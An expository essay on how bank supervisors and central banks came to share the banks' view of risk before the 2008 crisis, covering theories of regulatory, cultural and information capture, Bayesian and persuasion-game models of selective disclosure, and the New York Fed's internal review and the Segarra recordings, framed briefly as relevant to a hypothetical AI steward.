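# Cognitive capture of bank supervisors and central banks before 2008, and what it implies for an AI steward

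## Who supervised the banks before 2008, and what capture means

Regulatory capture is a process by which a regulated industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In the classic account, it works through self-interest, because the industry can supply the money, jobs, budgets or votes that officials or politicians want. Cognitive capture works through belief, as officials come to regard the industry's aims, assumptions and picture of reality as their own without needing to be bribed. The idea became more widely used after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, because central banks and bank supervisors had largely accepted the banks' own view of their risks beforehand. How far cognitive capture explains that acceptance is still disputed. The answer also matters for an AI steward, a hypothetical advanced AI system that people entrust with governing decisions.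 It would rely on others for information and for the feedback that trains it, and those suppliers might capture it in the same ways.

### The crisis in outline

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. A lender that keeps such a loan bears the loss if the borrower stops paying. In the years before 2008, American lenders sold many of these loans to larger firms, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors securities that paid out of the borrowers' monthly instalments. This process, called securitisation, spread the risk of default across the world and gave the original lender less reason to check whether a borrower could pay. US house prices began a dramatic fall in 2006 and mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2007, according to *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the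 crisis.

The losses did so much damage because many of the firms holding the securities had little capital, the owners' money that takes the first loss when assets fall in value. The five big American investment banks had as much as 40 dollars of assets for every dollar of capital, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report and Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, which repeats the figure. At that ratio a firm owes the other 39 dollars, and a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of its assets wipes out the owners. Much of the borrowing was overnight, so lenders could refuse to renew it the next morning. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the insurer AIG nearly did. Nobody could see clearly which firms held the bad mortgages or who owed what to whom, and in the panic, by the Commission's account, the credit markets seized up.

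By January 2011, more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking, and households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC Press Conference Transcript* (2011). The Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable, but four of its ten members dissented, as CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reported. Hennessey, one of the four, wrote *Dissenting Statement* (2011) with two colleagues. It rejected as too simple both the claim that too little regulation caused the crisis and the claim that too much did. So the view that the supervisors' failure was central to the crisis has had serious opponents from the start.

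### Who oversaw whom

A supervisor examines individual banks, and a regulator writes the rules. Most of the American agencies did both, and their territories overlapped.

| Body | What it oversaw before 2008 |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board, Washington | Bank holding companies (the parents of most large banks) and some state-chartered banks; it could also set standards for mortgage lending |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | Holding companies in its district, Citigroup among them, which it examined on the Board's behalf |
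| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks, meaning those with a federal charter, such as Citibank |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly make home loans, and their parent companies |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | The remaining state-chartered banks, and, as insurer of deposits, a second look at the other agencies' banks |
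| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities firms, and from 2004 the five big investment banks as whole groups |
| Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain | Nearly all financial firms, banks included |
| Bank of England | Interest rates and the stability of the system as a whole; it gave up supervising individual banks in 1998 |
| Basel Committee | No firms: central banks and supervisors from the main financial countries met there to agree minimum capital standards, which each country then wrote into its own rules |

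An American bank could choose its supervisor by choosing its charter. The Commission described the result as "a race to the weakest supervisor". The OTS is the usual example. According to the Senate investigation published as *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Congress created the OTS in 1989, after an earlier wave of thrift failures, and placed it within the Treasury. Its funding came from fees on the thrifts it supervised, so it lost revenue when a thrift left. The FDIC was a secondary regulator of the largest of these thrifts, Washington Mutual, and The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the OTS actively resisting the FDIC's efforts there.

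Bank supervisors had little oversight of some of the financial system. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) heard testimony that "shadow banks", financial firms other than regulated deposit-takers, had come to play a major role in global finance. These firms did much of the short-term borrowing that dried up in 2008.

Where supervisors did have authority, a great deal depended on how risky they thought an asset was. A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that the bank must fund with its owners' money. "Risk-weighted" means that an asset counts for less if the rules treat it as safe. If a bank's supervisor agreed that its mortgage securities were safe, the bank could hold more of them with the same capital and earn more in good years, whether or not anyone had set out to instil that belief.

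### From Stigler to a stricter definition

Before 2008 the American agencies mostly relaxed their regulation. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the law professor James Kwak (2014), lists the steps. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business, and later declined to enforce consumer-protection law against the non-bank subsidiaries of banking groups. All four banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements on securitised products. The SEC allowed the big investment banks to calculate their capital with their own internal models, and hardly used the oversight powers it got in exchange. When the OCC proposed two rules in 2003 that would override more state law, it received over 2,700 comment letters. The vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, but the OCC kept the core of the proposal.

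The standard economic theory of such behaviour comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce to get a subsidy, keep out new rivals, weaken substitutes for its product or fix prices. Firms often prefer barriers to entry over cash, since a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. Voters put up with this because a rule worth millions to a firm may cost each of them only a few dollars, too little to make learning about it worthwhile. Political parties, meanwhile, need the money and votes that an organised industry can deliver. One of Stigler's examples was banking, where by his account the FDIC had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the rate at which new banks entered the market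 by 60 percent.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. He found, for instance, that in the 1930s American states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and he inferred that railways fought trucks hardest on short routes, where the two competed. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, cite another possible explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. States with long hauls may have been less densely populated, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there, and a legislature that cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern. Later economists also softened the thesis. Sam Peltzman, who had put Stigler's theory into mathematical form in 1976, showed that a regulator seeking political support will balance the industry's demands against those of consumers, and so will rarely give the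 industry everything it wants.

Stigler's theory also fits 2008 awkwardly. It says that industries want regulation to keep out competitors, but the banks mostly wanted less regulation. It also assumes that officials sell favours. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, introduced an interview with Kwak by saying that there was no evidence that officials before the crisis knowingly acted against the public or that industry groups paid them to. That probably understates the role of material motives at the OTS, which collected fees from the thrifts it supervised. It is harder to dismiss as a description of the Federal Reserve, and it is the main reason people looked for a theory of capture that doesn't require officials to sell favours.

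Looking for one carries its own danger, which is that any bad decision that pleased a bank comes to count as capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wrote their definition to stop this. They accept that capture can consist in weaker rules or weaker enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. But they reserve the word for regulation that moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to show:

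- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss do not think a motive or a benefit is enough to show capture. Nearly every rule makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will always find some. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public gets less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may lead them to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are currently the more common error.

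### Capture through belief

Regulators can be captured through self-interest, which is called material capture, or through belief, which is called cognitive capture. The economist Willem Buiter wrote of officials who absorb the outlook of those they regulate "as if by osmosis", and Kwak's cultural capture is a version that works through group identity, status and relationships. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to these claims as to other claims of capture. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately brought it about for private gain.

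The strict definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes cases of cognitive capture in which officials absorb an industry's beliefs without anyone intending it. Suppose that bankers sincerely believed their mortgage securities were safe, and that examiners who worked beside them every day came to believe it too. The public would lose as much as if the bankers had lied, yet the case would not meet the strict definition. Even if we call this ordinary error rather than capture, its origin matters for prevention, because the error keeps reaching officials from the one group that profits from it. A wider range of sources might help prevent it, but more honest officials would not.

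Writers on the crisis suspect that banks' views could have reached supervisors by three routes. Staff moved in both directions between the agencies and the banks (the revolving door), supervisors and banks measured risk with the same models, and supervisors relied on the banks for much of their data about what the banks were doing. The revolving door can lead to both material and cognitive capture. Two examiners may write the same lenient report, one because she hopes to work at the bank (material capture) and the other because she spent ten years at a bank and still sees risk as her old colleagues do (cognitive capture).

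### Smiley v. Citibank

Kwak opens his chapter with a lawsuit about credit-card fees that illustrates how hard capture is to prove. Barbara Smiley, a Californian with two Citibank cards, sued the bank in 1992 over late fees of up to $15. She argued that California law forbade the fees, but South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, allowed them. Under the National Bank Act of 1864, a national bank may charge interest at the rate its home state allows, and the Supreme Court had held in 1978 that this covers customers in other states as well. The case therefore depended on whether a late fee counted as "interest". If it did, South Dakota's law applied and Smiley would lose.

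In March 1995, after a California trial court had dismissed her suit but while her appeal was still alive, the OCC proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. It adopted the rule in February 1996, less than three months before the Supreme Court heard the case, and it backed Citibank in court as well. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia took Smiley's side, and those of 14 states took the bank's. The justices ruled for Citibank unanimously. As the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N.A.* (1996) explains, they asked only whether the OCC's reading of an ambiguous word was reasonable, and it made no difference to them that litigation, "including this very suit", had prompted the rule. (The Court abandoned that kind of deference to agencies in 2024.)

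The OCC wrote a rule during a lawsuit, and the rule won the case for a bank that the OCC supervised. The OCC also had a public-interest argument. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency* argues that Congress wanted a national banking system, and that a bank would face extra cost and confusion if it had to fit its late fees to the varying and changing laws of 50 states. Kwak, who is critical of the policy, grants that lower costs of this kind could plausibly have made credit cheaper. The brief also traces the OCC's position to a 1955 letter in which a deputy comptroller told an inquirer that national banks in Pennsylvania could charge the late fees that the state allowed. Smiley's lawyers found a 1964 letter in which the Comptroller had said the opposite, but the Court dismissed it as too informal to count as policy.

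The 1955 letter makes it unlikely that Citibank planted the idea in the 1990s, but the OCC may still have been thinking like its banks for forty years. Kwak concludes that one cannot prove the agency acted against the public interest as people could have known it at the time. He says much the same of financial deregulation generally, since a policy that ends badly may still have been a reasonable bet. He finds a few decisions harder to defend, such as the OTS letting the thrift IndyMac backdate an injection of capital to look sounder than it was. Even there, one cannot tell from the act alone whether the officials were protecting their fee income, doing a favour or acting on an honest belief that the thrift was sound.

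Every kind of evidence for cognitive capture should therefore be tested against three narrower questions: did officials hold the banks' view, did they get it from the banks, and did it change what they did? The second question replaces the question of intent and is usually the hardest to answer. Officials and bankers had often studied the same economics and could both have learned from it that markets correct themselves, so they could have made the same mistakes without either having captured the other. The third question matters because an official who thinks like a banker may still act as a sceptic would if the law or politicians leave no other choice. Even a clear yes to all three would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires proof of harm and of purpose. In Smiley's case, only the first answer is clear. The OCC and Citibank agreed about late fees, and the OCC's rule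 decided the lawsuit, but the court papers do not show where the agency's view came from or whether an agency more distant from its banks would have written a different rule.

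## Theories of how a supervisor comes to think like a bank

Supervisors may have accepted the banks' view of risk for reasons other than bribery. Some theories hold that supervisors take on the outlook of the people they work beside, look up to or hope to join. Others hold that a supervisor can reason well and still go wrong, because the banks supply most of the information she relies on.

### Buiter's osmosis

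The term "cognitive regulatory capture" comes from *Central banks and financial crises* (Buiter, 2008), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2008, a few weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. The term describes officials who internalise, "as if by osmosis", the "objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they regulate.

This definition combines traits that a supervisor can have separately. A supervisor who has adopted a bank's perception of reality may still want to protect the public. Her mistake is about facts, so a bad enough run of loan losses might change her mind. A supervisor who has adopted the bank's objectives could see the same losses as a reason to help the bank.

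Buiter preferred to explain the osmosis through social psychology and the behaviour of small groups rather than the usual economic account of well-organised interests, but he did not spell out how it works. His evidence was the conduct of the Federal Reserve, which he thought far too responsive to Wall Street's fears. He claimed only that capture was "consistent with the observed facts", which is a weak claim because other explanations may be consistent with them too.

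In the Atlanta Fed's *An interview with Willem Buiter, chief economist, Citigroup* (2013), Buiter described a regulator who absorbs the industry's views and fears, and its sense of what can and should be done, through social and other direct contact, and whose independent judgment suffers as a result. He had once criticised America's overlapping agencies, but by 2013 he had come to favour them because, when several agencies watch the same bank, at least one will probably keep its distance. But the case of Washington Mutual, where the OTS resisted the FDIC, suggests that a sceptical agency is of little use if it cannot act.

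Others have used "cognitive capture" more loosely. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's FSA, applied it to regulators who work with a bank to solve problems when they should be enforcing the rules. An official could fall into this working habit without sharing any of the bank's beliefs.

### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak's theory of cultural capture explains the mechanism much more fully. It holds that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group (identity) or as their superior in wealth, learning or social standing (status), or from someone in their social circle (relationships). Kwak imagines an agency employee meeting a lawyer who represents a Wall Street bank. The two went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children may attend the same school. Any one of these facts could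 sway the employee, and in practice they often occur together.

Much of the evidence on identity comes from experiments that divide people into groups at random or by some trivial trait. In one by the economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier found something similar in a real organisation, the Swiss army's joint training programme for officers. Trainees were more trusting and more trustworthy towards members of their own platoon than towards other trainees. The army had assigned trainees to platoons at random, so they had not chosen comrades who resembled them.

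A supervisor can identify with bankers in this way, especially if she used to be one or expects to become one. Kwak counts 148 former employees of the financial agencies who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010, and remarks that the two sides are the same people at different points in their careers. A supervisor's identity also includes her idea of her own job. The argument that unrestricted late fees make credit cheaper will appeal more to a supervisor who sees herself as the steward of an efficient financial system than to one who sees herself as a defender of the little guy, even if both want ordinary people to be better off. Before 2010 no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers, so people rarely became bank supervisors for that purpose.

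Kwak tells a story from that year about staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visiting a large financial firm. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he mistook for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they worked for the firm's regular supervisor, which kept a team on the premises.

Kwak's argument about status relies partly on an experiment by Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel. They gave participants a trivia quiz and then awarded some of them stars. The participants thought the stars reflected their scores, but the awards were in effect random. Everyone then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players offered more to people with stars. Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants tended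 to copy the charitable gifts of high-status participants who gave first, and that high-status participants copied low-status first givers less often.

Bankers before 2008 had several kinds of status. They were rich, films and books had made them glamorous, and by one count 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work took jobs in finance. They also had the prestige of mathematics. When the banks proposed to calculate their capital requirements with statistical models, a supervisor who could not follow the equations had to choose between the old rules and the models. The old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The models had not been tested in practice, but famous economists supported them. Kwak admits that deferring to experts can be a sensible way to judge a theory one cannot check, so choosing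 the models does not show whether a supervisor was dazzled or merely prudent.

Relationships matter because people care what their acquaintances think of them. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti studied supermarket cashiers and found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could see her working. The effect disappeared when the cashiers' shifts hardly overlapped, which suggests that she cared about the opinion of people she would meet again. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman noticed a similar effect in himself after the Treasury invited him and others to meet its senior officials. He received no material benefit except cookies, but he came away flattered and more sympathetic to his hosts, and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little".

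None of these experiments involved a bank supervisor. Most of the participants were playing simple games for money, whereas an examiner makes professional judgments that she may have to defend to her superiors. So the experiments make Kwak's mechanisms plausible, but one cannot infer from them how strong those mechanisms are inside an agency. (Researchers have since tested identity on working supervisors.)

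Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most under these conditions:

- officials and the industry's representatives are very similar;
- the industry has a social purpose that officials can identify with;
- the industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status;
- officials and the industry have many social connections;
- the issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who would benefit from each policy.

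Banking before the crisis fits this list well. Kwak contrasts it with environmental regulation, where people often join the agency to protect the environment, and large campaigning organisations can stay in regular contact with officials, as the industry does.

People have always had friends and admired the successful, but Kwak argues that conditions had made these tendencies more likely to influence American regulators by the time they relaxed their rules. Law and past practice gave officials little guidance on new products such as complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets or events). As finance became more complicated, officials found it harder to judge proposals on their merits and relied more on their trust in whoever was making them. Lobbying had grown since the 1970s, and the gap between bankers' and officials' pay had widened a great deal.

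Kwak also lists rival explanations. Academic finance seemed to justify free markets, think tanks promoted them, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already wanted looser rules. Since there are always several possible reasons for a belief, he concedes that "in most cases it will be impossible to prove" that cultural capture was the deciding factor. He thinks cultural capture usually reinforces beliefs that already have respectable arguments behind them.

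This is a serious weakness, but the theory can still be tested. If Kwak is right, supervisors who are closer to the industry should on average be more lenient than similar colleagues who are further from it, and the difference should be largest where the products are hardest to understand. Researchers can look for that pattern across many supervisors even if they cannot determine what influenced any one of them.

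### When belief and self-interest agree

Belief and self-interest can strengthen each other, though the theory so far treats them as alternatives. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Because past actions are hard to undo, people often relieve the discomfort by changing their beliefs.

Suppose an examiner sees it as her job to protect ordinary people, but would also like to work at a bank one day. Going easy on the banks would help her career. Each lenient decision will trouble her if she believes the banks are harming their customers, but she can make the same decisions with a clear conscience if she comes to believe that free markets are good for ordinary people. Kwak writes that most regulators probably do not see themselves as trading influence for material gain, and that believing in free markets lets them avoid seeing themselves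 that way.

Her self-interest gives her a reason to adopt the belief, and the belief then hides the self-interest from her. Finding that she was entirely sincere would therefore not rule out a material motive, nor would finding that she had applied for jobs at banks prove that she was insincere. The belief may also outlast the motive that encouraged it. Kwak observes that an official who sides with one interest group purely for gain would switch if another made a better offer. An official who has come to identify with the group, or with its ideas, may respond neither to a better offer nor to a good argument. If he is right, a ban on taking jobs at banks would work better on new examiners than on those who had spent years reconciling their decisions with their consciences.

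### Flooding and selecting information

Supervisors also depend on the banks for facts. Jansen and Aelen (2015), in *Biases in supervision*, draw on the psychological literature and their own experience as supervisors at the Dutch central bank. They note that a supervisor may have far too little information in one case and far too much in another, and that biases affect how she uses it. Under the halo effect, one good experience with a bank leads her to credit it with other virtues. Under confirmation bias, she looks for information that supports what she already thinks and ignores the rest. Jansen and Aelen suspect that capture through such unnoticed processes is a greater threat than open lobbying, but they offer no measurements.

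Information capture is influence gained by controlling, selecting or flooding the information an official relies on. The law professor Wendy Wagner's version of the idea concerns flooding. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) points out that American agencies must consider everything anyone submits about a proposed rule. Courts limit the length of briefs, but comments to agencies have no length limit, and the sender does not pay for the time it takes to read them. An industry with money can therefore send a stream of letters, technical studies and petitions. Public interest groups cannot afford to read and answer it all, and some give up. The agency's staff are then left with one well-funded party, a lopsided record and a threat of lawsuits mostly from one side. They will probably not give way on everything, but Wagner expects the pressure to affect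 some of their choices.

This process does not require friendship or admiration, and it can work on officials who are determined to resist. It can also happen without anyone planning it, since each participant has its own reasons to submit too much information. Wagner developed the theory from rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, so it does not transfer directly to bank supervision, where much of the work is private examination with no public comments. But bank examiners also have limited time to read. An examiner at a large bank can read only a small fraction of its records, so it matters a great deal who chooses which ones.

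For example, a supervisor wants to know whether a bank's loan book is dangerous. Before she reads any loan files, she puts the chance at 20 percent. Any one file has a 90 percent chance of looking clean if the book is sound and a 50 percent chance if it is dangerous.

She draws five files at random, and all of them look clean. That would happen with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if the book were sound, and with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, if it were dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the book is dangerous:

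(0.2 × 0.5⁵) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5⁵ + 0.8 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.013

The chance has fallen from 20 percent to about 1.3 percent, and she can reasonably move on to another bank.

Now suppose that the bank picks the five files from a batch of twenty. On average, eighteen files in the batch will look clean if the book is sound and ten if it is dangerous. Either way, the bank can almost always find five. A bank with a dangerous book would fail to do so only about 0.6 percent of the time, so the calculation becomes:

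(0.2 × 0.994) ÷ (0.2 × 0.994 + 0.8 × 1.000) ≈ 0.199

The supervisor has learned almost nothing from the five clean files, because the bank picked them. If she forgets that, she will think the risk is 1.3 percent when it is still nearly 20 percent. She can make this mistake even though every file is genuine and nobody at the bank has said anything false.

The result depends on how much choice the bank has:

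| What the supervisor sees | Chance that the book is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No files | 20% |
| Five clean files, drawn at random | 1.3% |
| Five clean files, picked by the bank from ten | 13.5% |
| Five clean files, picked by the bank from twenty | 19.9% |
| Fifteen clean files, picked by the bank from twenty | 0.5% |

In the last row the bank still picks the files, but a dangerous book would contain fifteen clean files out of twenty only about 2 percent of the time. The supervisor can protect herself by drawing files at random, or by asking for more clean files than a bad bank could find. But more files take longer to read, and flooding uses up her reading time.

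### Why selection should fail, and when it does not

Many economists would say the supervisor in the example is being naive. She knows the bank wants to look safe, so she should be suspicious of whatever it leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, formalized this argument as what he called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, can show or withhold each piece of its data but cannot misreport it. A decision-maker, such as a customer or a regulator, sees what the interested party shows and then acts. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the interested party discloses everything that matters to the decision. He credited Sanford Grossman, who had written about product warranties in 1980, with essentially the same argument.

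To see why, suppose that every bank has twenty files and that the supervisor has time to read them all. A bank with twenty clean files will show all of them to stand out. A bank that shows only nineteen must then be hiding a bad one, so it gains nothing by hiding it. Once banks with nineteen clean files also show everything, a bank that shows eighteen must be hiding two bad ones, and so on down to the worst bank. Economists call this unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same chain among companies deciding what to tell investors. The supervisor ends up assuming that any file she has not seen is bad. If a bank showed five clean files and kept back fifteen, she would count all fifteen as bad and be almost certain that its book was dangerous.

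This argument depends on several conditions that supervisors often cannot meet. When a supervisor cannot meet them, banks may be able to capture her by selecting what she sees.

The supervisor must be able to take in all the evidence. Milgrom also showed that when a decision-maker can absorb only some of it, the interested party shows the most favourable pieces, and the decision-maker assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. A supervisor who has time for only five files out of twenty is in this position. If she is properly sceptical, she will arrive at 19.9 percent, so the bank has not deceived her. But she still does not know whether the book is dangerous, and she may have to decide anyway.

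The supervisor must also know what information the bank has. Milgrom assumed that the decision-maker can detect any withholding, and acknowledged that this means being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when the decision-maker is unsure how much the other side knows. A bank that hands over no internal study of its subprime loans may be hiding an alarming one, or may never have carried one out. Since the supervisor cannot tell which, a bank that is hiding a study can pass for one that has none. Her legal power to demand documents partly solves this, but it works best for documents she knows exist.

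Another condition is that what the bank does report should be true and checkable. A supervisor can check a loan file against a payslip, but she has nothing similar to check a bank's estimate of its losses in a housing crash that has not happened.

The supervisor then has to act on her suspicion. A customer who distrusts a salesman can leave the shop, but supervisors, as Jansen and Aelen note, must be able to justify their judgments in court. "The bank did not show us these files, so they must be bad" would be difficult to defend.

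The supervisor's scepticism is the condition that connects this argument with Buiter's and Kwak's. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may be able to rely on a single interested party if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and that party's preferences. A supervisor who thinks of the bankers as colleagues, or as cleverer than she is, will not assume that the missing files contain bad news. Kwak expects officials who identify with the industry to trust its information more. If so, cultural capture may allow banks to mislead supervisors by selecting which evidence to show them, and that evidence will in turn seem to justify the supervisors' trust.

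Milgrom and Roberts also asked whether a decision-maker benefits from hearing several interested parties. Competition between the parties is generally not enough to protect her if she is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It helps more when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because she then needs less knowledge and sophistication of her own. Before 2008, bank supervisors seldom heard from parties whose interests opposed the banks'. Kwak notes that few people came to Washington to protect ordinary people from banks, and the imbalance was still large after the crisis. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, chairman of the agency that regulates American derivatives markets, estimated that more than 90 percent of the 475 meetings held there in the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

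## What official inquiries and internal reviews found

After the crisis, governments and agencies on both sides of the Atlantic investigated why supervisors had missed it. Their investigators could question officials and read confidential papers, so they were better placed than outside scholars to learn what supervisors had thought. Most found that supervisors had trusted the banks too much, but they disagreed about why.

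### The New York Fed's review of itself

In the spring of 2009, the New York Fed's new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to find out why the institution had failed. According to *Inside the New York Fed* (Bernstein and Geier, 2014), Dudley gave Beim unlimited access on the understanding that the results would stay secret. Beim and Christopher McCurdy wrote a 27-page report that drew on about two dozen interviews.

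The inquiries and reviews found that supervisors had wrongly assumed that banks would control their own risks and that markets would correct themselves. An examiner who believes both has little reason to challenge a bank's strategy, because she thinks that its managers understand the business better than she does and that investors will punish them for a mistake before she needs to.

Supervisors also relied on the banks' own information systems, and they avoided confrontation so that banks would keep sharing information. The law requires a bank to hand over whatever the New York Fed asks for, but a friendly banker can tell an examiner what to ask for. The examiner could lose that help by showing distrust, so she may stop being sceptical to stay on good terms.

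Beim and McCurdy wrote that "a number of people believe that supervisors paid excessive deference to banks" and were therefore less forceful in finding problems and following them up. In a footnote, they quoted a supervisor who had told them, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior New York Fed officers later asked Beim to remove the quote, but he refused. He recalled that they gave no argument but "were embarrassed."

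This is probably the most quoted evidence of capture from inside an American supervisor. Three weeks is a short time to start trading favours for a job at a bank, so the remark fits Buiter's idea of capture by osmosis better than self-interest. But it is one unnamed person's impression, and it is unclear from the quotation whose capture he saw or what they did differently as a result.

Beim and McCurdy also described deference to superiors. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, managers decided by consensus, and findings became milder with each layer of review. From outside, this looks the same as deference to banks, because the bank receives a gentle letter either way. But an examiner who defers to her superiors may see a problem clearly and report it, only for her managers to water down the finding, whereas deference to the bank may keep her from seeing the problem at all or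 from pressing the point.

Beim's account of the years before the crisis suggests that the second kind mattered a good deal. He told Bernstein and Geier that Fed officials had noticed risk building and had sat through lengthy presentations about it, but that no one ended those meetings by proposing immediate steps. At least some officials therefore did not share the banks' confidence, so cognitive capture cannot fully explain why they failed to act.

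The two kinds of deference can also combine. The New York Fed stationed "relationship managers" inside the big banks and sent in risk specialists to examine particular subjects. Some specialists complained that the relationship managers acted as gatekeepers and were too deferential to the banks' management. If findings need everybody's agreement, the people closest to the bank can weaken all of them. Such an agency could act as though the banks had captured it even if most of its staff still had independent views.

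Beim had advised the New York Fed once before, in 1997, when he recommended that it spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and monitor them continuously instead of holding one examination at the end of the year. Both ideas were sensible, but they increased the daily contact through which Buiter and Kwak think capture works. In 2009 he and McCurdy advised the New York Fed to hire independent-minded experts, even at the risk of "disruptive personalities", and to assess employees partly on their willingness to contradict their managers.

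### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had helped banks comply with rules for more than 13 years, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She seemed to be the kind of examiner Beim had wanted. Seven months later the New York Fed fired her. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published stories based on the recordings.

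The main dispute was whether Goldman had a policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra concluded that it had no policy that met the Fed's guidance, which called for a firm-wide one. In April 2012 examiners who did the same job at other banks agreed with her, according to Segarra and another examiner who was present. Then one of her colleagues pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, repeatedly asked her whether they could just say that the bank had a policy but needed to improve it. She refused to change her finding but offered to accept it if her superiors overruled her. A week later Silva fired her, saying that the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to put her own judgment ahead of "everyone else's".

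Segarra sued, claiming that the New York Fed had punished her for her finding. A judge dismissed the case without ruling on the merits, because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under. The New York Fed told Bernstein and Geier that it had dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds" and that it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said that it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. She did not dispute that she had applied. Two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that Goldman's code would not count as a firm-wide policy under the Fed's guidance. Some colleagues found Segarra abrasive, but a former examiner who had worked with her called her "a breath of fresh air".

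Silva does not sound like an admirer of Goldman on the recordings. In January 2012 Goldman told its supervisors about a deal to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander, for a fee, so that Santander would appear to need less capital. Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to question Goldman hard about it. He said the New York Fed's general counsel restrained him, not wanting the Fed "to assert powers it doesn't have". Silva here resembles the sceptic whom the law leaves no choice, although Segarra thought the team could have found firmer grounds for action if it had looked.

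Another examiner wanted to go easy on Goldman so as not to discourage the bank from telling the team about such deals in future, a reason Beim would have recognised. He suggested assuring Goldman's managers that the team's questions were not necessarily criticism. This is the clearest sign on the recordings of deference to a bank. The pressure on Segarra to go along with her colleagues is better evidence of deference within the agency than of deference to Goldman.

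Unlike interviews, the recordings show what officials said at the time. But Segarra decided what to record, and journalists chose which passages to publish. The events also took place three years after the crisis. The recordings suggest that some of the habits Beim described survived his report, but they cannot show how common those habits were before 2008.

### The lenders that the Fed did not examine

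The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission made Beim's report public in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents. The Commission's own inquiry was far larger, with more than 700 witnesses. The Commission called the Federal Reserve's failure to stop the flow of bad mortgages the "prime example" of officials ignoring warnings.

Many subprime loans came from nonbank finance companies owned by a bank's parent, such as Citigroup's CitiFinancial. The Fed supervised the parents, but in January 1998 it formally adopted a policy of not routinely examining the finance companies for compliance with consumer law and not investigating complaints about them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a preliminary staff report, quotes the Fed's explanation that this had been its practice "all along". In a 2003 supervisory letter,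 the Fed said the policy remained in place.

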